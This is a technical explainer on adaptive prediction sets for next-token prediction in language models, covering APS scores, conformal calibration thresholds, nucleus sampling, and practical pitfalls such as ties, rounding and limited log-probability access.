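# Adaptive prediction sets for next-token prediction in language models

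## What is a prediction set for the next token, and why not just take the top 90% of probability?

A large language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. A prediction set is a list of candidate tokens, built to contain the actual next token with a frequency the user chooses in advance, such as 90%. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) are one way to build such lists. The lists are longer when the model spreads its probability over many candidates and shorter when a few candidates hold nearly all of it. For the words "The capital of France is", Kotla and Kotla (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, used a modified form of APS with the small model Gemma-2B and obtained four candidates: "Paris", "the", "a" and "located". Only "Paris" is a city, because the set lists possible next tokens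 and the sentence can continue in several ways.

A language model gives each candidate for the next token a probability, and text generators routinely take the most likely candidates until their probabilities add up to 90%. The resulting set can contain the actual next token noticeably more or less than 90% of the time.

### Tokens, logits and temperature

Language models work with tokens, which are words, word pieces and special symbols such as the one that marks the end of a text. The vocabulary is the fixed list of all tokens a model can predict. Kotla and Kotla give a range of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens for modern vocabularies, with Gemma-2B at the upper end. The context is the tokens the model has read before the position it predicts.

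For each context the model computes one real number per token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. Logits can be negative and have no fixed sum, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$\hat p(v \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{u \in V} \exp(z_u/T)}$$

Here $x$ is the context, $V$ the vocabulary, $z_v$ the logit of token $v$, and $T$ a positive number called the temperature. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are the ones the model learned in training. A lower temperature widens the gaps between logits and moves probability towards the highest-ranked tokens, while a higher one flattens the distribution. Changing the temperature never reorders the tokens or reduces any token's probability to zero. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) notes that low temperatures thin out the long tail of improbable tokens without removing it.

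A toy example from *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of the effect. The vocabulary has three tokens, with logits 3, 2 and 0. The last column lists the tokens needed to reach 90% of the probability, counting from the most probable.

| Temperature | Token a | Token b | Token c | Top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.924 | 0.076 | 0.001 | a |
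| 1 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 | a, b |
| 2 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 | a, b, c |

### Scoring a model on text that already exists

Training adjusts a language model to give high probability to the tokens of real text. At each position, the model receives the real preceding tokens, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the real next token.

Researchers measure coverage in the same way. They give the model the beginning of an existing text, record its probabilities for the next position, and look up the token the text has there, which is the reference token. They then append the reference token to the context, however low the model ranked it, and repeat the process for the next position. This is usually called teacher forcing. It turns a passage of a few hundred tokens into a few hundred pairs of context and reference token.

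When a model generates text freely, there is no reference text to check its prediction sets against. For this reason, Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024) could not measure coverage in free generation in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, and fed the model the reference tokens instead. A coverage figure therefore describes how often the sets contain the next token of existing text.

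The reference token is the one that appears in the text, whether or not it is factually correct. If the text reads "The capital of France is located on the Seine", the reference token after "is" is "located", so a set that holds only "Paris" does not contain it. If the text contains a factual error, the erroneous token is the reference. Aboulalaâ makes a similar point about the model's probabilities, noting that a high probability means the text is typical, not that it is true.

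### What a prediction set promises

Let $X$ be a context, $Y$ its reference token and $C(X)$ the set built for that context. The user picks a miscoverage level $\alpha$, the share of misses he or she will accept; $\alpha = 0.1$ asks for 90% coverage. The promise is

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The new context has the subscript $n+1$ because the method first uses $n$ held-out pairs of context and reference token, called the calibration set, to decide how large the prediction sets must be. In *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) define the probability over all $n+1$ pairs, so it averages over the random draw of the calibration set as well as over new contexts and their tokens.

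This property is called marginal coverage because it holds on average across positions. Suppose a method's prediction sets always contain the reference token in the easy 80% of positions, but only half the time in the hard 20%. Its marginal coverage is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which meets the 90% target. A user who cares about the hard positions would want 90% coverage in each context separately, which is called conditional coverage. Romano and colleagues note that no method can guarantee conditional coverage without strong assumptions about the data.

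A set that contains the entire vocabulary always includes the correct token, so coverage alone doesn't make a set useful. In *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020) therefore want sets that are small, but larger for harder cases. Always listing five candidates might reach the coverage target, but it wouldn't show the user which cases are hard. Ulmer and colleagues have in mind a tool that suggests the next word to a human translator, who needs a list of plausible options that is short enough to read.

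### Top-p sets, and what their 90% refers to

The sort-and-add procedure is known as top-p or nucleus sampling. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* to improve generated text rather than to achieve coverage. When they sampled from the full distribution of OpenAI's GPT-2, the output drifted into gibberish. They blamed the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together receive too much probability. Aboulalaâ calculates that if the tail holds 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly include at least one token from it ($1 - 0.97^{500} \approx 1$). The model then conditions on that token as it would on any other.

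Nucleus sampling cuts the tail off. At each step it keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens $V^{(p)}$ for which

$$\sum_{v \in V^{(p)}} \hat p(v \mid x) \ge p,$$

rescales their probabilities so that they sum to one, and draws the next token from them. Holtzman and colleagues found that the nucleus usually holds between one and a thousand tokens. According to Aboulalaâ, the method is now the default in deployed conversational systems, with $p$ between 0.9 and 0.95.

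This condition resembles the coverage formula, but it does not involve the reference token, so anyone can compute a top-p set without real text to compare it with. Coverage is how often the next token in real text is in the set, so measuring it requires real text. In the toy table, the three temperatures produce three different sets, each holding at least 90% of its own distribution. Changing the temperature does not change how often a, b and c actually follow the context, so the three sets could have the same coverage only if b and c never occurred.

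Adding up probability works when the probabilities are correct. Romano and colleagues begin with an imaginary oracle that has the true probability of every outcome in every context. For the oracle, the top 90% is the smallest non-random set with at least 90% coverage in each context. Even then, coverage can exceed the target because an outcome can't be partly included. In their example, the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so a set with a 50% target must include the first outcome and covers 60%. A real model has only estimates, so the guarantee no longer holds. Overconfidence lowers coverage and including whole tokens raises it, so it is hard to predict whether a given model's coverage will be above or below $p$.

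Ulmer and colleagues measured how often plain nucleus sets with a 90% target contained the reference token. For the translation model M2M100, the version with 400 million parameters covered 92.1% of reference tokens from German to English and 92.6% from Japanese to English, while the version with 1.2 billion parameters covered 83.4% and 79.6%. The larger model's German–English sets missed one reference token in six even though they averaged 38% of the vocabulary. Two OPT models, open language models from Meta, covered 89.1% and 89.5% on web text. These models are small by current standards, and the exact percentages will not carry over to others. But the variation is a reason not to simply take the top 90% of probability, because a user could not have told from the probabilities alone that one model's coverage was 93% and another's was 80%.

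A simple fix is to set the cutoff using held-out data. As Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, if sets with 93% of the estimated probability cover 90% of held-out cases, the cutoff should be 93%. APS does this with a precise score for each candidate and a small correction for the finite number of held-out cases.

### Three things called calibration

In the literature, "calibration" can mean a property of probabilities, a way of rescaling them, or the choice of a cutoff. A model can be calibrated in the first sense even if its top-p sets don't have the right coverage.

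A model is calibrated when its probabilities match frequencies. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right. They found that the image classifiers of the time were clearly overconfident. Language models fresh from pretraining seem to do better. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) cite strong evidence that these base models are typically calibrated on the next token. They argue that correcting a systematic mismatch would be an easy way to lower the training loss, so training should already have done it. In their own experiments, which concern the meaning of whole answers, they found that later instruction-tuning by reinforcement learning breaks the match.

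Even if a base model is calibrated by the definition of Guo and colleagues, its top-p sets can contain the correct token less often than their total probability implies, because that definition considers only the top-ranked token. Suppose a model gives its first token a probability of 0.6 in every context, its second 0.3, and all the others a combined 0.1. If the first token is right 60% of the time, the model is perfectly calibrated in their sense. But if the second is right only 10% of the time, the top-90% set, which consists of these two tokens, contains the correct token only 70% of the time. A stronger form of calibration, in which every token's probability matches its frequency, would rule this out, but it is much harder to achieve with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

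Temperature scaling adjusts the model's probabilities using a single temperature, chosen on held-out data so that the model's confidence better matches its accuracy. Guo and colleagues found this surprisingly effective on most of their datasets, but it doesn't guarantee how often a prediction set will contain the actual next token.

Setting a conformal threshold leaves the probabilities unchanged and uses held-out data to find the cutoff at which the sets contain the reference token often enough. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this "conformal calibration" to distinguish it from the "traditional calibration" of the probabilities. The coverage guarantee does not require well-calibrated probabilities, though poorly calibrated ones usually make the sets larger.

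Temperature scaling and conformal prediction interact. *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* (2024) proves that a lower temperature raises APS scores and argues that it shrinks the average set. The experiments in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) show that changing the temperature trades off the size of the sets against their conditional coverage. The temperature that best calibrates the model's confidence therefore need not be the one that gives the most useful sets.

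### Where the method comes from

Conformal prediction, the general theory behind the threshold, goes back to work by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik in 1998. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos, Vovk and others proposed the version that sets aside a calibration set and leaves the trained model untouched, so an expensive model doesn't have to be retrained. Romano and colleagues introduced the score in 2020, for classification in general. The same year, Angelopoulos and colleagues named the method "Adaptive Prediction Sets", applied the score to image classifiers and found the sets larger than necessary. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023) first applied this approach to next-token distributions in *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*. They tested whether a top-p set contains the right word with probability $p$ and found that it does not for OPT models on Wikipedia text.

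## How is the APS score of a token computed?

The APS score of a candidate token is the total probability of the tokens the model ranks above it, plus all or a random part of the candidate's own probability. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a low score means the token is near the top of the model's ranking. The score depends on the context as well as the token, so "located" can score 0.3 after one sentence and 0.99 after another.

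### The calculation, step by step

The first step is to compute the softmax probability $\hat p(v \mid x)$ of each token $v$ in the context $x$. The second is to sort the vocabulary from the most probable token to the least. The third is to add up the probabilities of all tokens ranked above the candidate:

$$A(x, v) = \sum_{u \text{ ranked above } v} \hat p(u \mid x)$$

The last step adds the candidate's own share. The deterministic score includes all of it, while the randomised score includes a fraction $U$, a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1:

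$$s_{\text{det}}(x, v) = A(x, v) + \hat p(v \mid x)$$

$$s_{\text{rand}}(x, v, U) = A(x, v) + U \cdot \hat p(v \mid x)$$

Here is the calculation for "The capital of France is", with a vocabulary of only eight tokens and invented probabilities.

| Token | Probability | Mass above | Deterministic score | Randomised score, U = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.200 |
| the | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.580 |
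| a | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.748 |
| located | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.852 |
| in | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.920 |
| not | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.962 |
| one | 0.015 | 0.98 | 0.995 | 0.986 |
| zebra | 0.005 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

Suppose the reference token is "a", which has probability 0.12. The two tokens ranked above it have a total probability of 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70, so its deterministic score is 0.70 + 0.12 = 0.82. With $U = 0.4$, its randomised score is 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.748.

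The tokens can be pictured as segments laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each as long as the token's probability. "Paris" covers 0 to 0.50, "the" covers 0.50 to 0.70, and "a" covers 0.70 to 0.82. The deterministic score is the right-hand end of the token's segment, and the randomised score is a random point inside it. The segments don't overlap, so the random draw never changes the order of the tokens. A cutoff falls inside at most one segment, so, as Angelopoulos and colleagues say, the randomisation never affects the inclusion of more than one label.

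Calibration requires only the score of the reference token in each held-out context, while building a prediction set requires the score of every candidate token. Sorting the candidates by probability once and taking a running sum of the probabilities gives all of these scores.

### Adding a random share or subtracting one

Some authors write the randomised score the other way round. They sum the probabilities down to and including the candidate, then subtract a random part of the candidate's own:

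$$A(x, v) + \hat p(v \mid x) - U \cdot \hat p(v \mid x) = A(x, v) + (1 - U) \cdot \hat p(v \mid x)$$

If $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1, $1 - U$ is too, so both versions give scores that are uniformly distributed over the same segment. The two scores can differ only for a particular draw of $U$. The subtracting version gives "a" a score of 0.82 − 0.048 = 0.772 when $U = 0.4$ and 0.748 when $U = 0.6$.

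In one paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues define their sets with the adding version and compute their calibration scores with the subtracting one. This is harmless because each example has its own independent draw of $U$.

### Where the score comes from

Romano and colleagues derived the score from their oracle, which takes the most probable outcomes until their true probabilities $\pi$ add up to at least a target $\tau$. To hit the target exactly, the oracle sometimes leaves out the last outcome, with a probability equal to the overshoot divided by that outcome's probability. Suppose the eight probabilities in the table are the true ones and the target is 0.75. The oracle takes "Paris", "the" and "a", which total 0.82, so the overshoot is 0.07. It then drops "a" with probability 0.07/0.12, or about 58%, and keeps it 42% of the time. The coverage is therefore 0.70 + 0.42 × 0.12 = 0.75.

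The oracle makes this choice by drawing one number $U$ and dropping the last outcome when $U$ is no larger than that ratio. Romano and colleagues define the score of a label as the smallest target at which the label enters the oracle's set, for a given draw of $U$. Working this out gives the APS formula:

1. If the target is no more than $A(x, v)$, the outcomes above $v$ already reach it, and $v$ stays out.
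2. If the target is more than $A(x, v) + \pi_v$, the oracle must go beyond $v$, so $v$ is in whatever the draw.
3. In between, $v$ is the last outcome. It stays in when $U > (A(x, v) + \pi_v - \tau)/\pi_v$, which rearranges to $\tau > A(x, v) + \pi_v - U\pi_v$.

The label $v$ enters the prediction set once the target passes $A(x, v) + \pi_v - U\pi_v$. This is the version of the randomised score that subtracts $U\pi_v$. APS uses the same formula with a model's estimated probabilities.

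### What the scores look like when the model is right

If the model's probabilities match the true ones, the randomised score of the reference token is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in every context. The reference token is drawn with a probability equal to the length of its segment on the line, and $U$ then gives a uniformly random point within that segment. The score is therefore a uniformly random point on the whole line.

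The algebra is short. Take a value $t$ that falls inside the segment of token $v$. The score is at most $t$ if the reference token ranks above $v$, or if it is $v$ itself and the random point falls to the left of $t$:

$$P(s_{\text{rand}} \le t \mid X = x) = A(x, v) + \pi_v \cdot \frac{t - A(x, v)}{\pi_v} = t$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the context. A cutoff of 0.90 would therefore give 90% coverage both after "The capital of France is", where several continuations are plausible, and in a context where the next token is nearly certain. Romano and colleagues stress this advantage over most other scores, whose distributions vary from one input to another even when the probabilities are perfect, so that a single cutoff gives different coverage for different inputs.

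When the model is imperfect, the scores are usually not uniform, and the shape of their distribution shows what is wrong. In the earlier example, the model gives the second token a probability of 0.3, but that token is right only 10% of the time. As a result, 70% of the randomised scores fall below 0.90 and the other 30% lie between 0.90 and 1. If those 30% are spread evenly, the cutoff that covers 90% of reference tokens is about 0.967. Uniform scores across a whole dataset don't prove that the model is right in each context, though, because overconfidence in some contexts can cancel underconfidence in others.

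### Deterministic scores run higher

The deterministic score takes the right-hand end of the segment, so it is never below the randomised score. If the model's probabilities are correct, it is higher on average by half the sum of the squared probabilities. In the eight-token context, the reference token's deterministic score averages 0.657 and its randomised score averages 0.5. With twenty equally likely tokens, the average difference is only 0.025.

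The gap between the deterministic and randomised scores is widest when one token has most of the probability. Suppose that in some context two tokens have true probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03. The deterministic score of the reference token is 0.97 in 97% of cases and 1 in the rest, so its 90% quantile, the smallest value that at least 90% of scores do not exceed, is 0.97. The 90% quantile of the randomised score is 0.90.

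A threshold well above 0.90 therefore does not prove that a model is badly calibrated. Kotla and Kotla report a threshold of 0.9847 for standard APS with a 90% target. If they used deterministic scores, a perfect model could have the same threshold on text where the next token is often nearly certain.

Deterministic scores are also less comparable between contexts. A cutoff of 0.95 accepts five tokens after "The capital of France is" but none in a context where the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.03, even though the first token is an excellent candidate. The randomised score mostly avoids this. With a cutoff of 0.90, the set contains the dominant token when $0.97\,U \le 0.90$, which happens in 93% of draws, and is empty in the other 7%. Coverage is then exactly 90%, but the sets are somewhat arbitrary, since two users with the same context can get different ones.

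For a given threshold, the two versions differ by at most one label, so Angelopoulos and colleagues consider the choice of little practical importance. One label matters a good deal in a set of one or two tokens, though hardly at all in a set of several hundred. A tool that shows people a list of candidates would do better with the deterministic score, which gives the same list every time and covers slightly more than the target.

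### A simpler score: LAC

The most obvious score for a token is one minus its probability:

$$s_{\text{LAC}}(x, v) = 1 - \hat p(v \mid x)$$

LAC, short for "least ambiguous set-valued classifier", produces prediction sets that contain every token whose probability is above a fixed cutoff. LAC and APS rank the tokens within one context in the same order, but they differ in how they compare tokens from different contexts. LAC gives a token with a probability of 0.05 a score of 0.95 in every context. The deterministic APS score of such a token is 0.95 if it is "in" from the table, 0.99 if it comes second to a token with a probability of 0.94, and 0.05 if it is the most probable token in a context where the distribution is very flat.

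Suppose, for example, that the model's probabilities are the true ones. In 95% of contexts the distribution is peaked, with two tokens at 0.97 and 0.03, and in the other 5% it is flat, with twenty tokens at 0.05 each. The target coverage is 90%, and there is enough calibration data to ignore the finite-sample correction. Under LAC, 92% of the reference tokens score 0.03, so the cutoff is 0.03. The cutoff for randomised APS is 0.90.

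| | LAC | Randomised APS |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage in peaked contexts | 97% | 90% |
| Coverage in flat contexts | 0% | 90% |
| Coverage overall | 92% | 90% |
| Average size, peaked | 1 | 0.93 |
| Average size, flat | 0 | 18 |
| Average size overall | 0.95 | 1.78 |

LAC meets the target with smaller sets, but it returns empty sets in the flat contexts, where a user most needs a list. APS spreads the misses evenly, but this requires sets of 18 tokens in the flat contexts.

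Romano and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with ten classes, where they could supply the true probabilities. In the part of the data where coverage was worst, APS kept to the 90% target, while a single cutoff on the probability fell well short. The APS sets were slightly larger.

The difference in average set size between APS and LAC can be much larger when the probabilities are estimated. For the image classifier ResNet-152, which chooses among 1,000 classes, Angelopoulos and colleagues report an average of 1.76 classes for LAC and 10.4 for APS at the same 90% coverage. When the classifier ranked the true class fourth to sixth, LAC sets contained it 23% of the time and APS sets 68%. This comparison puts any method with small sets at a disadvantage, since a set of two classes cannot contain the fifth-ranked class. Still, it shows that LAC keeps its sets small by often missing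 the true class in difficult cases. LAC provably gives the smallest average set for a given coverage if the probabilities are correct, while APS suits someone who wants the set to grow with the model's uncertainty.

### Ties and rounding

The formulas assume that no two tokens have the same probability, but in a language model many do. Models often compute logits in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which can represent only 128 different values between 8 and 16 and another 128 between 4 and 8. In a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, many must share a logit, and therefore a probability, with another token.

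Suppose two tokens are tied with a probability of 0.05 each, and the more probable tokens total 0.90. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend ordering tied tokens at random, which gives one a deterministic score of 0.95 and the other 1.00. A program that adds a token's own probability to those of strictly more probable tokens gives both 0.95. Kotla and Kotla's published algorithm adds up all tokens at least as probable as the candidate, so both get 1.00. Any of these rules is safe if the program applies it to calibration and new contexts alike, but a rule that favours the reference token is unsafe. For example, if a programmer scored reference tokens using only the strictly more probable ones but built the sets from a sorted list, the calibration scores would be too low, and the sets would miss reference tokens that lose their ties.

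Rounding can distort the scores of tokens in the long tail. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ to a running sum close to 1 leaves the sum unchanged. If 250,000 tail tokens share 0.1% of the probability, they average $4 \times 10^{-9}$ each. When they are added one at a time in descending order, the sum stops increasing near 0.999, so nearly all of them get the same score and enter the prediction set together once the threshold reaches that value. Summing in 64-bit arithmetic solves the problem, as does summing from the least probable token upwards, because the small probabilities accumulate before larger ones are added.

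More precise sums don't help if softmax has already rounded the tail to zero. *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* describes this failure for an image classifier, ResNet18, at temperatures between 0.12 and 0.2. Lowering the temperature had made the sets smaller, but in this range they grew again and coverage rose above the target. The probabilities of unlikely classes had become zero, the threshold exceeded the scores of all classes, and some sets contained every class. Randomisation can't separate tokens with zero probability either, because it multiplies each token's probability by a random number, and the result is still zero.

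### When only the top few probabilities are available

Someone who runs an open model can read all its logits, but customers of a commercial model usually see much less. According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, a request can return the log-probabilities of at most 20 tokens per position, and sometimes returns fewer than requested. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, describes a similar feature for Google's Gemini models, which covers the chosen token and its top alternatives. The documentation of LangChain, a software library for building on such models, gives a range of 1 to 20 candidates.

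Some models return no log-probabilities. The migration advice in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* is to remove requests for them unless reasoning is switched off, which is possible on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Developers can use Anthropic's Claude models through software written for OpenAI's interface, but Anthropic's guide to doing so, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log-probability field as ignored. Support can also differ between successive models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported that requests for two or more alternatives worked on GPT-5.1 but caused server errors on GPT-5.2.

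A list of the 20 most probable tokens is often enough for APS. Every token ranked above a listed token is also on the list, so the listed token's score is exact if the model normalised the probabilities over its whole vocabulary. The deterministic score of an unlisted token must lie between the total probability of the listed tokens and 1. If an interface returned only the top five tokens after "The capital of France is", the scores from "Paris" to "in" would be exact, and the score of "zebra" would be between 0.95 and 1.

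The simplest solution is to give every unlisted token an infinite score, both in calibration and in new contexts. The threshold stays finite if few enough reference tokens are missing from their lists. With 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, the threshold is the 901st smallest score, so it is finite if at most 99 reference tokens are missing. If more are missing, the threshold is infinite, and only the full vocabulary has the promised coverage.

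Leaving cases with unlisted reference tokens out of the calibration set would lower coverage. If 8% of reference tokens are unlisted and the user discards those cases, the sets cover 90% of the remaining 92%, or about 83% of the total.

vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, also returns at most 20 log-probabilities by default, but the person who runs the server can avoid the problem by raising the limit to the whole vocabulary, according to the forum thread *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*. The thread also suggests giving missing tokens an arbitrary low log-probability, such as −100. For APS this is worse than giving them an infinite score, because each missing token then gets a score equal to the total probability of the listed tokens, for instance 0.95. If the threshold is higher than that, the set includes every missing token.

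### A formula that counts the candidate twice

Where they introduce APS, Kotla and Kotla print a different formula. They sum the probabilities down to and including the candidate, and then add $U$ times the candidate's probability:

$$A(x, v) + \hat p(v \mid x) + U \cdot \hat p(v \mid x)$$

This formula counts the candidate's own probability once in full and again in part. For "a" with $U = 0.4$, it gives 0.82 + 0.048 = 0.868 instead of the correct 0.748. The plus sign looks like a mistake, since a minus sign would give the subtracting version. The algorithm later in the paper has no random term and computes the deterministic score.

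The double count moves each token's score out of its own segment, and more probable tokens can move further. "Paris" can now score anything from 0.50 to 1.00, so it can score higher than less probable tokens. With $U = 0.9$, the scores are 0.95 for "Paris", 0.88 for "the", 0.928 for "a" and 0.972 for "located". At a threshold of 0.93, the set would contain only "the" and "a" and would exclude "Paris", the most probable token.

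Sets like this are poor, but over many contexts they would still contain the reference token at the guaranteed rate. The guarantee depends only on where the reference token's score in a new context ranks among the calibration scores. If a program makes the same error in computing the calibration scores and the new scores, the threshold shifts along with the scores. The guarantee holds even for a meaningless score. If each token's score were a random number between 0 and 1, the threshold would be about 0.90, and the sets would contain the reference token 90% of the time because they would contain 90% of the vocabulary, which is some 230,000 tokens for Gemma-2B.

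An error in only one of the two places does affect coverage. In the context with true probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03, the correct randomised scores give a threshold of 0.90. If the program then builds its sets with the doubled formula or the deterministic score, the dominant token scores at least 0.97 and is always excluded. Every set for that context is therefore empty, and its coverage is zero.

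## How is the threshold set, and how is the token set then built?

The threshold is one of the calibration scores. To find it, the user scores the reference token in each of $n$ held-out contexts, sorts the scores from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The prediction set for a new context consists of every token whose score is at most this threshold. The usual symbol for the threshold is $\hat q$, pronounced "q-hat".

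### The procedure

This version uses the randomised score. Replacing every random number with 1 gives the deterministic version.

```
FIX the model, prompt format, temperature, mask, score and alpha

CALIBRATE
for i = 1 to n:
    take a held-out context x_i and its reference token y_i
    p   = the model's next-token probabilities after x_i
    U_i = a random number between 0 and 1
    s_i = (total of p over tokens ranked above y_i) + U_i * p[y_i]
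sort s_1, ..., s_n from smallest to largest
k     = ceiling((n + 1) * (1 - alpha))
q_hat = the k-th score in the sorted list, or infinity if k > n

PREDICT, for each new context x
p   = the model's next-token probabilities after x
U   = a new random number between 0 and 1
set = every token v for which
      (total of p over tokens ranked above v) + U * p[v] <= q_hat
```

The calibration part runs once and produces only the number $\hat q$. The settings in the first line must stay the same in both parts. A threshold found at temperature 1 might not give 90% coverage at temperature 0.7, with a new prompt format, or with a compressed version of the model.

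The calibration text should be text the model did not see in training. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, explain that a model tends to fit its training data too closely, so its scores there are lower than on new data and the threshold comes out too low. Language models are trained on much of the public web, so it is safer to calibrate on private text or text newer than the training data. The contexts should also resemble those in which the sets will be used, and preferably come from different documents, because neighbouring tokens depend on each other.

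### A worked example with 19 scores

Take $n = 19$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, and suppose the sorted randomised scores are

0.11, 0.18, 0.24, 0.31, 0.37, 0.42, 0.48, 0.55, 0.60, 0.64, 0.69, 0.73, 0.78, 0.81, 0.85, 0.88, 0.91, 0.93, 0.97.

The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th score is 0.93. The formula uses 20 instead of 19 because it counts the new reference token's score along with the other 19, and that score is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks.

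In the eight-token example, where the prompt is "The capital of France is", $U = 0.4$ gives the fifth token, "in", a score of 0.920, which is below the threshold, and the sixth, "not", a score of 0.962, which is above it. The set therefore has five tokens: "Paris", "the", "a", "located" and "in". With $U = 0.8$, the score of "in" rises to 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.94, which is above the threshold, so only the first four tokens remain.

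The token "In" is included whenever $U$ is at most 0.6, so the set has five tokens in 60% of draws and four in the rest. The sets hold 93% of the model's probability on average, so calibration has in effect replaced the top 90% with the top 93%.

The same sorted list works for other targets:

| Target coverage | Position | Threshold | Set size with U = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 0.88 | 4 |
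| 90% | 18 | 0.93 | 5 |
| 95% | 19 | 0.97 | 6 |
| 99% | 20 | infinite | 8 (the whole vocabulary) |

### The smallest usable calibration set

A 99% target calls for the 20th of 19 scores, which does not exist. This happens whenever the position is greater than $n$:

$$(n+1)(1-\alpha) > n \iff \alpha(n+1) < 1 \iff n < \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1$$

A 90% target therefore needs at least 9 calibration examples, a 95% target 19, a 99% target 99 and a 99.9% target 999. With fewer examples, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates set the threshold to infinity, so the prediction set is the whole vocabulary. This set rules out no tokens, but the method cannot guarantee the target coverage with a smaller one.

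The largest score is too low a threshold to use in place of infinity. With 19 examples and a 99% target, the threshold would be 0.97, and the sets would contain the reference token only about 95% of the time, because the new score has a one in twenty chance of being the highest. No APS score should exceed 1, so a threshold of 1 is nearly right, but rounding errors can push the running sum slightly above 1 and exclude the least probable tokens from a set that should contain every token.

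A calibration set of the minimum size can give an unreliable threshold. With 9 examples and a 90% target, the threshold is the largest of the nine scores, so a single typo in the calibration text can push it close to 1 and make every later prediction set enormous. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) uses about 500 examples for an image classifier. Large calibration sets are easy to build for language models because ordinary text needs no hand labelling. Ravfogel and colleagues obtained 245,923 positions from 10,000 Wikipedia sentences.

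With that many scores, the "+1" in the formula hardly matters. It raises the threshold by at most one place, here from the 221,331st score to the 221,332nd. With 20 examples, it raises the threshold from the 18th score to the 19th, and omitting it would lower the guaranteed coverage from 90% to 18/21, or about 86%.

### Why tuning needs its own data

A user can adjust the scores before calibrating. A lower temperature can shrink the sets, a mask can exclude tokens that make no sense in the application, and a penalty can raise the scores of tokens far down the ranking. The guarantee still holds if the user chooses these adjustments without looking at the calibration set.

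Choosing a mask from the calibration data can reduce coverage on new text. Suppose 1,000 calibration examples contain 400 different reference tokens, and a user masks the rest of the vocabulary. On the calibration set, the prediction sets are small and the mask never removes a reference token. But if 20% of the reference tokens in new text are not among the 400, coverage can be at most 80%. If the user had chosen the mask on other data, it would have masked some of the calibration examples' reference tokens. Those tokens would have had infinite scores, like unlisted tokens, and the threshold would have risen to compensate.

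Other kinds of tuning cause a milder form of the same problem. If a user tries fifty settings and keeps the one with the smallest sets on the calibration data, those sets will be small partly because of luck with those examples. The scores will tend to be higher on new text, so the threshold will be too low. Redrawing the random numbers until the threshold looks good is also tuning, and so is picking $\alpha$ after seeing the set sizes.

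How much coverage the user loses by tuning on the calibration set depends mainly on how many numbers they tune. *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared tuning on the calibration set with tuning on separate data. The experiments used APS with image classifiers, and the calibration sets had 2,500 examples for CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 5,000 for ImageNet (1,000 classes). The table gives the extra deviation from the target coverage, in percentage points.

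| Object of tuning | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One temperature | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| A multiplier and an offset for each class | 1.13 | 6.63 |
| The network's final layer | 5.5 | 21.3 |
| The final layer, with the ranking of classes held fixed | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Reusing the calibration data to choose a temperature barely reduced coverage, but retraining the final layer on it reduced coverage by up to 21 points. The loss shrank as the calibration set grew, falling by about half between 6,000 and 10,000 examples for the per-class multipliers and offsets on ImageNet. A multiplier and an offset for every token in Gemma-2B's vocabulary would require about 512,000 parameters, so a language model could lose far more coverage this way than an image classifier.

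Zeng and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the loss. For a choice among $M$ settings it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2M)}{2n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2n}\,\sqrt{\log(2M)}}$$

With ten candidate temperatures and 1,000 calibration examples, the limit on coverage loss is about 5 percentage points. This is far more than the losses measured for temperature, and the paper acknowledges that its limits are not tight. Someone who reuses the data in this way can expect roughly 90% coverage but can prove only about 85%.

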